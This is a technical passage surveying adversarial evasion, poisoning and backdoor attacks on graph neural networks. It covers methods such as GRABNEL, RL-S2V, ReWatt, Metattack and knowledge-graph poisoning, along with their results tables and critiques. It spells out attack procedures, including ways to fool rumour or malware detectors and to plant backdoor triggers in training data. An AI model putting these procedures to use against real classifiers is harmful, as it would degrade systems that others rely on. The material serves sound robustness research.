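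Akhondzadeh and colleagues revived the idea in 2025 with EvA, which they tested on node classifiers for citation graphs and Amazon product networks. On CoraML, with a budget of 5 per cent of the edges at the attacked nodes, a search much like the 2018 one lowered a GCN's accuracy to 78.9 per cent, and EvA lowered it to 53.0. Most of the gain came from scoring candidates by the victim's accuracy instead of its loss. That change alone lowered accuracy to 54.0 per cent, while better mutations alone lowered it to 72.5.

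Neither improvement helps much against a single graph. Accuracy is the better score when many nodes share one budget, because an attacker who maximises the total loss wastes edge flips on nodes that the model already misclassifies. A single graph has one label, so its accuracy is either 1 or 0 and doesn't measure progress towards a misclassification. Akhondzadeh and colleagues had the same problem with single target nodes and went back to a margin loss for them. The improved mutations concentrate on edges that touch nodes the model still classifies correctly, but a graph classifier labels the whole graph, so it has no such nodes.

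EvA's single-node results are encouraging for trying it on whole graphs. With up to ten flips per node, the gradient attack PR-BCD failed on 16 CoraML nodes, while EvA failed on two. EvA's usual settings of 1,024 candidates and 500 rounds require about half a million model evaluations. Developers can run that many on their own model, but an outsider who pays for each query probably can't afford to.

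### How GRABNEL chooses its queries

Wan and colleagues designed GRABNEL to need far fewer queries. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a computationally light statistical model to the query results so far, then uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to pick the next query.

The statistical model takes each graph as a list of numbers. To produce this list, GRABNEL uses the Weisfeiler-Lehman procedure, which gives every node a new label that combines its own label with its neighbours' labels. The numbers are the counts of each new label. After one round, ethanol (C–C–O) has one carbon next to a carbon, one carbon next to a carbon and an oxygen, and one oxygen next to a carbon. Dimethyl ether (C–O–C) has two carbons next to an oxygen and one oxygen next to two carbons. The counts differ although both molecules contain the same atoms.

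More rounds would take in a wider neighbourhood around each node, but Wan and colleagues found that one round worked well. One round gives a coarse description of the graph. If all the nodes start with the same label, it records only how many nodes have each degree, so two flips that lead to the same degree counts give the regression identical inputs.

The regression predicts the attack loss L of an altered graph G′ from its counts φ:

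$$L(G')=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\phi_i(G')+\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\,1/\lambda_i)$$

Here ε is noise, and each weight α has its own λ, which the method estimates from the data. A large λ pushes the weight of an uninformative count towards zero. Without this shrinkage, a few dozen queries would be too few to fit a regression on what may be hundreds of counts.

GRABNEL then looks for the graph with the highest expected improvement. This is the average amount by which the graph's loss would exceed the best loss so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best loss so far is −1.0. One candidate has a predicted loss of −0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has −1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their expected improvements are 0.10 and 0.15, so GRABNEL queries the second, although its predicted loss is lower.

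The attack adds flips one at a time:

1. Query some random graphs that are one flip away from the current graph, and fit the regression.
2. Run a genetic search over graphs that are one flip away, using only the regression, and send the five most promising to the victim.
3. Stop if the label changes. Otherwise refit the regression and repeat step 2.
4. When the stage has used its 40 queries, keep the flip that raised the loss most and start the next stage from there.

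A later stage can reverse an earlier flip. The attacker gets 40 queries for every flip in the budget, up to 20,000 per graph. For an average graph, the limit is 200 queries in IMDB-M, 1,800 in PROTEINS and 6,640 in COLLAB. The attack uses few queries per flip, but a service's operator might well notice 1,800 near-identical proteins from one customer.

### Accuracy before and after the attack

The table shows test accuracy in per cent. The budget was 3 per cent of the squared number of nodes, except on REDDIT-MULTI-5K. This would have been too lenient there, so Wan and colleagues allowed 3 per cent of the edges instead, or 17 flips in an average graph.

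| Model | Collection | No attack | Random search | Genetic search | GRABNEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | IMDB-M | 50.53 | 47.43 | 47.82 | 45.23 |
| GCN | PROTEINS | 71.73 | 19.46 | 14.88 | 10.82 |
| GCN | COLLAB | 79.73 | 67.00 | 58.61 | 35.38 |
| GCN | REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 45.20 | 32.77 | 28.25 | 23.73 |
| GIN | IMDB-M | 48.85 | 40.44 | 39.68 | 38.22 |
| GIN | PROTEINS | 70.53 | 23.21 | 15.47 | 10.72 |
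| GIN | COLLAB | 80.80 | 73.01 | 72.34 | 57.33 |
| GIN | REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 48.40 | 42.77 | 42.35 | 29.27 |
| Graph U-Net | IMDB-M | 55.33 | 45.33 | 44.00 | 41.33 |
| Graph U-Net | PROTEINS | 79.46 | 75.00 | 75.00 | 58.80 |

GRABNEL did best in every row, but its lead on IMDB-M is small, and for the GIN it is smaller than the variation between the three runs. IMDB-M graphs have only 78 node pairs on average, so almost any search finds the useful ones. The lead is much larger on COLLAB and REDDIT-MULTI-5K, where random search tries only a tiny fraction of the possible changes. The REDDIT result is probably the most convincing, because a modest change of 17 flips in a graph with about 595 edges reduced the GCN's accuracy by nearly half.

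### What random search shows about the PROTEINS budget

Random search cut the GCN's accuracy on PROTEINS from 71.73 to 19.46 per cent. One explanation is that the budget is far too large, since 45 flips in a protein with 73 edges could turn it into a different structure. The attacker also draws up to 1,800 sets of flips for an average graph and needs only one to succeed, so a typical set may not fool the model. If each set had a 0.1 per cent chance of changing the label, the search would still succeed on 83 per cent of graphs. A tester should also report the accuracy after a single random set, to separate the effect of random flips from the effect of trying many sets.

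With the same budget, random search lowered Graph U-Net's accuracy on PROTEINS by only 4.5 points. Accuracy alone can't show whether the flips leave enough evidence for the right label and the GCN is unusually fragile, or whether Graph U-Net keeps predicting the original label even when the protein has changed too much for that label to apply.

Wan and colleagues also attacked the GCN with smaller budgets. They compared GRABNEL with a simpler method that goes through the same stages but picks its candidate flips at random.

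| Budget | Flips in a 39-node graph | Accuracy after GRABNEL | Accuracy after staged random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03n² | 45 | 10.82% | 10.12% |
| 0.003n² | 4 | 26.43% | 32.09% |
| 0.001n² | 1 | 52.59% | 60.51% |

A tenth of the original budget is enough to cut accuracy to 26 per cent, so the GCN's weakness doesn't depend on rewriting most of the protein. The original budget is a poor choice for comparing attacks, however, because at 45 flips the regression does no better than random choice. Its advantage of 6 to 8 points appears only when flips are scarce. The last row needs care because 0.001n² is less than one for any graph with fewer than 32 nodes. If the tester rounds down, the attacker can't change those graphs at all.

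Much of GRABNEL's success therefore comes from adding flips one by one and keeping the best, which is simple to code and needs no regression. The regression does matter on COLLAB, where GRABNEL reduced the GCN's accuracy to 35.38 per cent, compared with 49.80 per cent for staged random flips.

### Restricted edits and injected accounts

Wan and colleagues repeated the attack on the PROTEINS GCN, allowing new edges only between nodes within two steps of each other. This made no noticeable difference. Requiring every edit to be a rewiring within that distance lowered the success rate slightly. Both tests used the generous budget, which leaves plenty of alternatives when a rule forbids the best flips. With a budget of four flips, the same rules might lower the success rate more.

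On the rumour detector, where the attacker can only add fake accounts, GRABNEL reduced the effectiveness of the GCN by about a third. Random search also did fairly well because the graphs are small. If 20 accounts spread a story, the attacker can add one fake account, and if that account makes a single connection, there are only 20 places to attach it.

The test gives the attacker two advantages he would lack on a real platform. He sees the detector's probabilities, and he can try one arrangement of fake accounts, withdraw it and try another. On a live network, each query would mean creating accounts and posting replies in public. The detector labels stories as true, false or mixed, and the test counts any wrong label as a success. Someone spreading a false story presumably wants the label "true", so a class-targeted attack would be a better test.

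Wan and colleagues ran class-targeted attacks on the handwritten-digit classifier, where each edit swaps two edge weights, and found them surprisingly effective. In untargeted attacks, GRABNEL eventually fooled the model on every image, with an average of 1.84 swaps. Staged random swaps also fooled it on every image, but needed an average of 2.54.

### Where the successful edges lie

GRABNEL assumes that if one flip raises the loss a lot, other flips that share a node with it are more likely to do so too. It therefore generates candidates by taking the best graphs so far and changing one end of the flipped pair. The flips in successful attacks did lie close together, but Wan and colleagues left using that finding to improve the search for later work.

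In the rumour graphs, the attack connected fake accounts to accounts at the edge of the discussion, and almost never to the original tweet. This may be because the GCN gives less weight to messages sent to accounts with many connections. If a fake account's only connection is to an account that previously had d edges, its message arrives with a weight of 1/√(2(d + 2)), which is 0.41 when d is 1 and 0.07 when d is 100. But a hub would pass the disturbance on to more accounts, so the best position isn't obvious in advance, and a tester should search both hubs and accounts at the edge.

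On the connected-components graphs, Wan and colleagues noticed that successful attacks add edges more often than they delete them, and often create rings. They suggest that rings are rare in the training graphs and so cause misclassifications. That may be true, but under the experiment's rules every added edge closes a ring, because the attacker may not change the number of components and so can only join nodes in the same component. Testing the explanation would require comparing successful additions with permitted additions that failed.

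### RL-S2V: learning from labels alone

When the model returns only labels, the attacker cannot observe the loss it is trying to increase. RL-S2V, the main method of Dai and colleagues, instead learns from many graphs which kinds of edge flips tend to work. It treats an attack as a sequence of decisions. The state is the graph as altered so far, and each action flips one edge. The only reward comes after the last flip, +1 if the classifier's label is wrong and −1 if it is right.

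The attacker learns a function Q that estimates the final reward of each action. A graph with 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs to score, so RL-S2V splits the choice of an edge into two choices of a node. Q₁ scores each node a as the first end, and Q₂ scores each node b as the second end once a is fixed. With s for the current graph, the two functions should satisfy

$$Q_1(s,a)=\max_b\,Q_2(s,a,b),\qquad Q_2(s,a,b)=r+\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')$$

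where r is the reward, which is zero before the last flip, and s′ is the graph after the flip. After the last flip the second term drops out. Choosing an edge now takes about 200 scores instead of 4,950.

If Q₁ were exact, the attacker would lose nothing by choosing in two steps, but in practice a GNN only estimates it. Suppose flipping the edge between node a and one particular partner would fool the model, but flipping its edge with any of the other 98 would not. Q₁ has to score a highly because of that one partner, before the method evaluates any partner individually. If Q₁ scores a too low, the attacker never considers the right edge.

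The table shows accuracy on the connected-components task. Message-passing rounds refer to the victim model.

| Nodes per graph | Rounds | No attack | Genetic search (probabilities) | RL-S2V (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 3 | 98.20% | 39.07% | 41.93% |
| 15–20 | 4 | 98.87% | 65.33% | 70.20% |
| 15–20 | 5 | 99.07% | 85.87% | 91.27% |
| 40–50 | 5 | 97.93% | 42.48% | 49.47% |
| 90–100 | 5 | 98.20% | 61.13% | 64.67% |

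RL-S2V came within 3 to 7 points of the genetic search although it used only labels. Its weakest result was on small graphs with a five-round model, where accuracy fell only from 99.07 to 91.27 per cent. Much of this was due to the model's robustness, since even the genetic search, which had enough queries to try every flip several times, lowered accuracy by only 13 points.

The first three rows also show that clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Models with three and five rounds differ by less than a point without an attack and by almost 50 points under RL-S2V. Messages may be able to cross most components of a 20-node graph in five rounds but not in three. That would fit the five-round model doing poorly on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, but not its doing better on the largest graphs.

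The random baseline in the 2018 experiment flipped one edge and queried the model once. Wan and colleagues gave random search 400 queries on the smallest graphs and found it "a very strong baseline". Those graphs have at most 190 node pairs, so 400 independent draws cover at least 88 per cent of them on average, which is nearly an exhaustive search. GRABNEL used up to 100 queries per graph and did better than both random search and RL-S2V. It also used orders of magnitude fewer queries in total than RL-S2V, which has to query other graphs repeatedly during training.

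An attacker who can query the model about such a small graph can try every permitted flip. This takat most 190 queries, requires only predicted labels and finds a successful flip whenever one exists, so the attacker needs none of these methods.

### ReWatt: learning to rewire

*Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also trains an attacker on labels, but its method, ReWatt, only lets the attacker replace an edge u–v with an edge u–w, where w is two steps from u. The policy picks an existing edge, then which end to keep, then the new node to connect it to.

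The reward encourages short attacks. With a budget of K rewirings, each unsuccessful step gives a reward of −1/K, and changing the label gives a reward of 1 and ends the attack. If K is 10, success on the third rewiring gives a total reward of 0.8, while ten failures give −1. RL-S2V has no such incentive because it makes a fixed number of edits, although it can use spare ones on dummy edges. Ma and colleagues set K as a share of the graph's edges, so a budget of 5 per cent allows five rewirings, or ten flips, in a graph with 100 edges.

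They argue that rewiring is harder to notice than adding or deleting edges, because it disturbs the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix less. The Laplacian has the node degrees on its diagonal and −1 for each edge. For an eigenvector x, one rewiring changes the eigenvalue by approximately

$$(x_u-x_w)^2-(x_u-x_v)^2$$

For the smallest eigenvalues, nearby nodes tend to have similar entries in x, so both terms are small and partly cancel. The derivation shows only that the smaller effect is likely, although Jin and colleagues describe it as proved, and exceptions are easy to find. In the chain 1–2–3–4, ReWatt can replace 3–4 with 3–1, which leaves a triangle and an isolated node. The second-smallest eigenvalue, which measures how well connected the graph is, then falls from 0.59 to zero. Adding 3–1 without deleting anything raises it to 1, which is a smaller change.

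That rewiring also changes the number of connected components, so it would change the right answer in the connected-components task. A tester who relies on rewiring to guarantee that an attack is subtle should at least check that the graph stays connected.

### Finding the boundary with labels only

The attack in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) needs no training on other graphs. It gives each pair of nodes a value between 0 and 1 and flips the pair, adding or removing an edge, if the value is at least 0.5. The relative sizes of these values define a direction away from the clean graph. The attacker scales all the values in proportion and uses a binary search to find the distance in that direction at which the label changes.

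This distance varies smoothly even though the classifier returns only labels. For example, suppose a graph has two candidate pairs, and flipping the first is enough to change the label. In the direction (0.8, 0.6), the first value reaches 0.5 at a distance of 0.625. Turning the direction slightly towards the first pair, to (0.9, 0.44), shortens the distance to 0.556. The attacker can therefore tell that the turn helped, which they could not have learned from the label of a single altered graph.

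A short distance doesn't always mean few flips. At a distance of 0.71, one direction gives the values 0.61 and 0.35, which flip one pair, and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, which flip two. Mu and colleagues therefore minimise a measure that depends on both distance and direction. To improve a direction, they nudge it at random and use one query to find out whether the nudge helps, without measuring by how much. On an IMDB collection, this cut the number of queries to 13.9 per cent of what the attack otherwise needed. The method has to start from an altered graph that already fools the model, so it first finds one with a coarse search based on the graph's structure.

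On the NCI1 molecules, with a stated budget of 10 per cent of the edges, the attack succeeded on about 92 per cent of test graphs, compared with about 75 per cent for RL-S2V. It changed 4.33 edges on average. However, the budget formula divides the number of changes by N(N − 1), where N is the number of nodes, so it measures a share of all possible pairs of nodes. For a typical NCI1 molecule, with 30 atoms and 32 bonds, 10 per cent of the edges is three changes, while 10 per cent of the pairs is 43. An average of 4.33 changes is hard to reconcile with the smaller limit, so the experiments probably used the larger one. The attack made few changes on average, but a success rate at this budget isn't comparable with one from a test that limits the attacker to 10 per cent of the edges.

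Akhondzadeh and colleagues object that an attack which estimates gradients from queries can at best match PR-BCD, which computes them exactly, and that this attack doesn't scale to graphs with a few thousand nodes. Scaling matters less for molecules than for citation networks. The first objection doesn't account for a difference between the methods. PR-BCD computes how the loss responds to partial edges, whereas every query here uses a graph with whole edges, so the estimates avoid the error of predicting the effect of a whole edge flip from a gradient. A direct comparison on the same graph classifier would show whether this makes up for the coarser information.

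### No queries on the attacked graph

RL-S2V can also attack a graph without querying the classifier on it, because it learns a general policy. Dai and colleagues trained it by querying the classifier on 1,500 graphs, then applied it to 150 new ones without further queries. The table shows the accuracy of five-round models on the new graphs.

| Nodes per graph | No attack | One random flip | RL-S2V |
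|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20 | 97.33% | 98.67% | 92.00% |
| 40–50 | 98.67% | 87.33% | 44.67% |
| 90–100 | 98.00% | 80.00% | 61.33% |

An attacker without queries can't try several flips and keep the best, so a single random flip is the right baseline here. RL-S2V beat this baseline by 43 points on the medium graphs, where it did about as well as on the graphs it had trained on. The model evidently makes the same kind of mistake on many graphs, and a policy can learn to trigger it. On the small graphs, RL-S2V added only about eight errors to those the model already made, and the random flip corrected two.

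Both sets of graphs came from the same random generator, and the attack targeted the same trained model in both cases. Real collections vary more, so a policy trained on one family of molecules might not work on another. The attacker also needs many similar graphs and permission to query the model about them. This approach suits someone who must keep disguising new graphs, such as a malware author who releases a new variant every day. Someone who has only one graph to disguise, and can query the model about it, would do better to use the queries on that graph.

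## Attacking the training data

The attacks on graph classifiers described so far change the input graph but not the victim model. A poisoning attacker edits the training data, and so has to predict how each edit will affect training.

### The two-level problem

Let A be the clean graph, A′ the poisoned one and θ the model's weights. Within the usual budget, the attacker solves

$$\max_{A'}\ L_{\text{atk}}(\theta^*,A')\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}L_{\text{train}}(\theta,A')$$

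The problem on the right is ordinary training, which has a different solution for every A′. To know the exact effect of one flip, the attacker has to train a model on the graph with that flip. On Cora, finding the best single flip this way would take 3.7 million training runs.

A small example shows what poisoning can do that evasion can't. Suppose a model scores each node as w·h, where h is the sum of the node's own feature and its neighbours' features, and the sign of the score determines the class. A training node with feature 1 and no edges has a target score of 1. Training starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error, which gives w = 0.1h = 0.1. A test node elsewhere in the graph, also with feature 1 and no edges, gets a score of 0.1.

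Now the attacker connects the training node to a node with the feature −3. The training node's h becomes −2, training gives w = −0.2, and the test node's score falls to −0.2. The model puts the test node in the wrong class, although nothing near that node has changed. The added edge affects the test node only by changing w during training.

### Metattack

The best-known attempt to solve the two-level problem directly is Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, designed for global attacks on node classifiers. It treats the graph like a training setting, such as the learning rate, and asks how the loss after training would respond to a small change in each entry of A. If training takes T gradient steps of size α, this meta-gradient is

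$$\frac{dL_{\text{atk}}}{dA}=\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial L_{\text{atk}}}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA},\qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t,A)$$

The term ∂L/∂A is the gradient an evasion attacker would use. The other term follows the edit's effect on the weights back through every training step. In the example, the evasion gradient for the new edge is zero, and the meta-gradient of the test node's score is −0.3, exactly the change that occurred.

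Meta-gradients can still mispredict the effect of fully adding or removing an edge. If the model in the example were trained until it fitted the training node perfectly, w would be 1/h. The meta-gradient on the clean graph would then be +3, which predicts a higher score for the test node, but adding the edge would lower the score from 1 to −0.5.

The attacker doesn't know the test labels, so he can't compute the loss he wants to raise. Metattack's strongest version trains a surrogate on the clean graph, takes its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as if they were true, and attacks those. It then repeats these steps:

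1. Train the surrogate from new random weights, for 100 steps in the experiments.
2. Compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes, and reverse its sign for pairs that already have an edge.
3. Flip the pair with the highest value that passes the degree-distribution test and leaves no node without edges.

An implementation should follow the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, because the main text defines an attack loss to minimise but then chooses the flip that would increase it.

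The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after training on a graph in which the attacker had changed 5 per cent of the edges. DICE had all the true labels, including those of the test nodes.

| Graph | No attack | DICE | Gradient with weights held fixed | Metattack | Metattack with true test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 16.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 24.5 | 21.0 |
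| Citeseer | 28.5 | 28.9 | 28.3 | 34.6 | 34.2 |
| PolBlogs | 6.4 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 22.5 | 25.6 |

An attacker who ignores how the attack changes the model's weights achieves almost nothing. Knowing the true test labels helped only on PolBlogs, so the labels predicted by the surrogate model are usually good enough.

Another test separated the damage to the model's weights from the damage to its input. A GCN trained on the clean Cora-ML graph classified 85 per cent of nodes correctly on that graph and 83 per cent on a poisoned version with a quarter of the edges changed. A GCN trained on the poisoned version classified only 52 per cent correctly on the clean graph, so restoring the graph after training would not repair the model.

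About 80 per cent of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML added edges, mostly between nodes of different classes. DICE also adds edges between classes but does much less harm, so the choice of edges clearly matters. Zügner and Günnemann could not explain what makes Metattack's edges so damaging. When the attacker saw only 30 per cent of the nodes and could change 10 per cent of the edges, the error rate rose to 21.2 per cent on Cora-ML. On Citeseer it rose to 28.7 per cent, barely higher than without an attack.

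### When edges are also the labels

In the node attack, a flip changes the model's input but not the training labels. An attacker who also wants to influence the labels needs another method, such as adding fake nodes with labels he chooses, as in the NIPA attack that Jin and colleagues describe.

A link predictor usually trains on the graph it will later complete, and the edges of that graph are its training labels. Adding or removing one edge therefore changes both the messages passed between nodes and the label the model learns for that pair, and this is also true of SEAL.

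The effect on the labels is large in the graph auto-encoder, which scores pairs by the dot product of their vectors. For a pair with predicted link probability p, a training step pushes the dot product up in proportion to w(1 − p) if the graph has that edge, and down in proportion to p if it doesn't. The weight w is the number of absent pairs divided by the number of links, which is about 816 for a training graph with Cora's 2,708 nodes and 4,488 links.

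| Edit | Score before | Push before | Push after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a false link | 0.1 | 0.1 down | 734 up |
| Delete a real link | 0.9 | 82 up | 0.9 down |

In this example, adding the false link changes the training signal about nine times as much as deleting the real one, not counting any effect on messages. An attacker who poisons this model's training data should therefore find it easier to fake links than to hide them.

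Because edges serve as both input and training labels, the ban on editing the target link also matters more. If an attacker adds the target link to the training graph, the model learns it as a known fact. In a poisoning test, the poisoned matrix must replace the clean one both as the model's input and as the matrix it learns to reproduce. If it replaces only the input, the model still learns from the correct labels and the test will underestimate the damage.

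### Poisoning a variational graph auto-encoder

*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* uses meta-gradients to attack the variational auto-encoder. The attacker trains his own auto-encoder on the clean graph and adds up the loss on the target link over all training rounds. He then differentiates this sum with respect to the adjacency matrix and makes the possible edits with the largest gradients until the budget runs out.

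The budget was 1 to 5 per cent of all links in the dataset. The table shows how often the attacks changed the prediction for a single link on Cora. The random baseline removes links and reconnects them elsewhere.

| Attack | Hide, 1% | Hide, 5% | Fake, 1% | Fake, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | 10% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| IGA | 25% | 30% | 55% | 60% |
| DICE | 30% | 35% | 60% | 65% |
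| Projected gradient descent | 35% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Metattack | 35% | 45% | 65% | 70% |
| New attack | 45% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Faking links was much easier than hiding them for every method. The paper's tables show this, although its text states at one point that hiding succeeds more often.

Each rate comes from 20 attempts, so at the smallest budget the new attack hid only two more links than Metattack. Its perfect score for fake links may come from adding the target link itself, which the pseudocode doesn't forbid. If so, the model simply learned the link from its training data. Rerunning the experiment with the target link excluded would show whether the attack still succeeds.

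The budget is also much larger than it sounds. One per cent of Cora's 5,429 links is 54 changes, all aimed at one link, whereas two average nodes have about eight edges in total. On PubMed, 5 per cent is 2,217 changes. Surprisingly, half the links survived attacks of this size, and raising the budget from 54 to 271 changes on Cora hid only one more link in 20. A likely reason is that the attack computes its gradient only once, so later flips can cancel earlier ones. Metattack, by contrast, retrains its surrogate after every flip.

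The paper also runs a global attack on the set of test links and adds two more baselines, which attack node vectors through contrastive learning. It reports AUC and average precision only in plots. Both measures fall as the budget grows, and the new attack lowers them slightly more than the other methods.

### Predicting the retrained loss of node embeddings

An attacker can't differentiate through the random walks that DeepWalk learns from. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, avoid both the walks and the training by using an earlier result, that DeepWalk is equivalent under certain assumptions to factorising a matrix. That matrix is log(max(M, 1)), taken entry by entry, with

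$$M=\frac{\text{vol}(A)}{Tb}\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^r\Big)D^{-1},\qquad P=D^{-1}A$$

where D holds the node degrees, vol(A) is their sum, T is the length of the window that DeepWalk moves along each walk, and b is the number of random negative examples per real one. The entries of P^r are the probabilities of getting from one node to another in r random steps.

With K numbers per node, the best possible vectors reproduce the part of the matrix that belongs to its K largest singular values, σ₁ to σ_K. The loss after training is whatever they leave out:

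$$L=\sqrt{\sum_{p>K}\sigma_p^2}$$

The attacker no longer has to solve the inner problem, because they can compute the loss of a fully retrained model from the singular values. But recomputing the singular values for each possible flip would still take too long on a large graph.

Bojchevski and Günnemann therefore drop the logarithm and estimate the singular values from the solutions of Au = λDu, where each vector u is scaled so that uᵀDu = 1. If the attacker flips the edge between i and j, each eigenvalue changes by approximately

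$$\Delta\lambda=\pm\big(2u_iu_j-\lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\big)$$

with a plus sign for adding and a minus sign for deleting. For example, suppose λ is 0.9 and the corresponding vector has positive entries in one community and negative entries in another. Adding an edge between nodes with the entries 0.1 and −0.1 lowers the eigenvalue by 0.038, while adding one between two nodes with the entry 0.1 raises it by 0.002. The attacker computes the vectors once and then needs only a little arithmetic per flip.

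For 20,000 random flips on Cora, the shortcut's estimate of the loss had a correlation of 0.90 with the loss computed from the full matrix. A gradient-based estimate had a correlation of only 0.11. Here too, gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes, predicted the effect of whole flips poorly.

A higher loss means worse vectors in general, but an attacker who wants to change the predictions for particular links needs to know how the vectors change. Bojchevski and Günnemann derive a similar approximation for the eigenvectors. For each candidate flip, they estimate the new vectors, score the target pairs by dot product and compute the average precision. They keep the flips with the lowest average precision, then retrain DeepWalk to measure the actual effect.

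On Cora, the targets were a random tenth of the links and three times as many absent links, and the attacker could not edit any target pair. Flipping around 12.5 per cent of the edges lowered performance by almost 10 per cent, and deletions did more damage than additions. The effect is modest compared with that of IGA, which hid more than 90 per cent of Cora links from DeepWalk when attacking them one at a time. But IGA had a separate budget for each link, whereas this attack had about 1,000 flips for all of its targets, roughly 800 links and 2,400 absent ones.

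*Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) attacks link prediction based on DeepWalk and LINE, a related method. The attack relies on the gradient of the training loss being zero at the end of training. If an edge's weight changes slightly, the node vectors must move until the gradient is zero again, and the attacker can use this condition to work out how retraining would change them. The attacker can then optimise the edge weights by projected gradient descent.

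### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Titanic, directed by, James Cameron). Embedding models learn a vector for every entity and relation. TransE, for instance, scores a triple by how close the sum of the subject and relation vectors is to the object vector. To test a model on a missing fact, researchers have it score every entity as the subject or object and check where the right one ranks.

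An edit adds or deletes a whole triple, so the attacker also has to choose a relation. FB15k-237, a standard dataset of general facts, has 272,115 training triples that could be deleted, but its 14,541 entities and 237 relations can form about 50 billion triples. The attack succeeds if it lowers the rank of the right answer, which is usually measured by mean reciprocal rank (MRR) or by Hits@10, the share of right answers ranked in the top ten.

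Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, allow one edit per target triple, next to the target. They look for the training triple that contributed most to the prediction. An influence function estimates this contribution as

$$\phi(z,x)=g(z)^{\top}H^{-1}g(x)$$

where g(z) and g(x) are the gradients of the loss for the target z and the training triple x, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product H⁻¹g(x) approximates how far the weights would move if the model trained without x, so the formula does the same job as Metattack's unrolled training. A much simpler method picks the triple whose feature vector points in the direction closest to the target's.

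The table shows DistMult's MRR on 100 targets after the deletions and retraining. DistMult scores a triple by multiplying its three vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. WN18RR is a graph of English word meanings.

| Triple deleted for each target | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random, anywhere | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Random, next to the target | 0.87 | 0.66 |
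| Highest influence function | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Most similar direction | 0.25 | 0.56 |

On WN18RR, deleting one well-chosen triple per target severely degrades the model's predictions, and the simple similarity measure chooses triples as effectively as the influence function. WN18RR has only about two training triples per entity, compared with about 19 in FB15k-237, so a prediction on WN18RR may depend on a single fact.

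On FB15k-237, deleting 100 random triples out of 272,115 lowered the MRR from 1.00 to 0.68, but the deletions themselves can hardly have caused this drop. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose only targets that the original model ranked first, and a retrained model won't rank all of them first again even without an attack. The best attack therefore lowered the MRR by about 0.12 relative to random deletion, rather than by the 0.44 measured against the original model. The same problem affects any poisoning test that selects targets the clean model predicted correctly, which is another reason to retrain on the clean data as a control.

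Additions were weaker, and the best lowered DistMult's MRR on WN18RR only to 0.89. The attacker makes an addition by taking the most influential triple and replacing one of its entities with a very dissimilar one. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (2021) describes an attack that adds triples that lead the model to infer a decoy, a false triple that pushes the target down the ranking.

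An attacker who doesn't know which facts will matter later has to damage the whole graph. In *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) learn logical rules from the graph, such as "someone born in a city was born in the country where the city lies". They then delete triples that follow from the most reliable rules, or add triples implied by rules they have corrupted. The table shows Hits@10 in per cent on WN18RR after a tenth of the triples were deleted. CompGCN is a GNN, and RNNLogic predicts links with logical rules.

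| Model | No attack | Random | Similarity attack, adapted | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 49.90 | 45.20 | 47.45 | 42.39 |
| CompGCN | 53.80 | 48.42 | 49.76 | 44.31 |
| RNNLogic | 52.49 | 46.62 | 49.43 | 36.34 |

The adapted attack uses one of Bhardwaj and colleagues' similarity methods to target random training triples, because the test triples are unknown. It did less damage than random deletion, so an attack that works well against specific triples can be poor at reducing a model's overall performance.

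On FB15k-237, rule-based deletion beat random deletion by only 0.2 to 1.1 points for the five models that don't use rules. Adding false triples hardly affected the GNNs. With about 8,700 added, R-GCN's Hits@10 on WN18RR was 42.69 per cent, compared with 42.49 on clean data.

### Poisoning separate graphs

A graph classifier trains on hundreds or thousands of separate labeled graphs. Flipping an edge changes one training graph but not its label. The test graphs contain none of the edited edges, so the ∂L/∂A term in the meta-gradient is zero and the attack can work only by changing the learned weights.

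Metattack could in principle be applied to a graph classifier. The meta-gradient would have an entry for every pair of nodes in every training graph, which is at least 800,000 pairs for the 1,113 graphs in PROTEINS. But few attackers can make small edits throughout a dataset. Someone who contributes to a shared dataset of malware or transactions controls only a few examples, but can change everything about them, including their labels.

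A backdoor attack suits this kind of access. The attacker plants a small subgraph, the trigger, in some training graphs and gives those graphs a label he chooses. A model trained on these data learns to associate the trigger with that label. The attacker can later add the trigger to a new graph to get the same label.

The goal is different from Metattack's, which is to make the model bad at its task. The owner of a badly poisoned model may notice its low accuracy on a clean validation set and never use it. A backdoor attacker wants the model to stay accurate until a trigger appears. With G⊕g for a graph that contains the trigger g, and y_t for the attacker's chosen class, he wants the trained weights to make

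$$\sum_{(G,y)}\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(G),y\big)+\sum_{G}\ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(G\oplus g),y_t\big)$$

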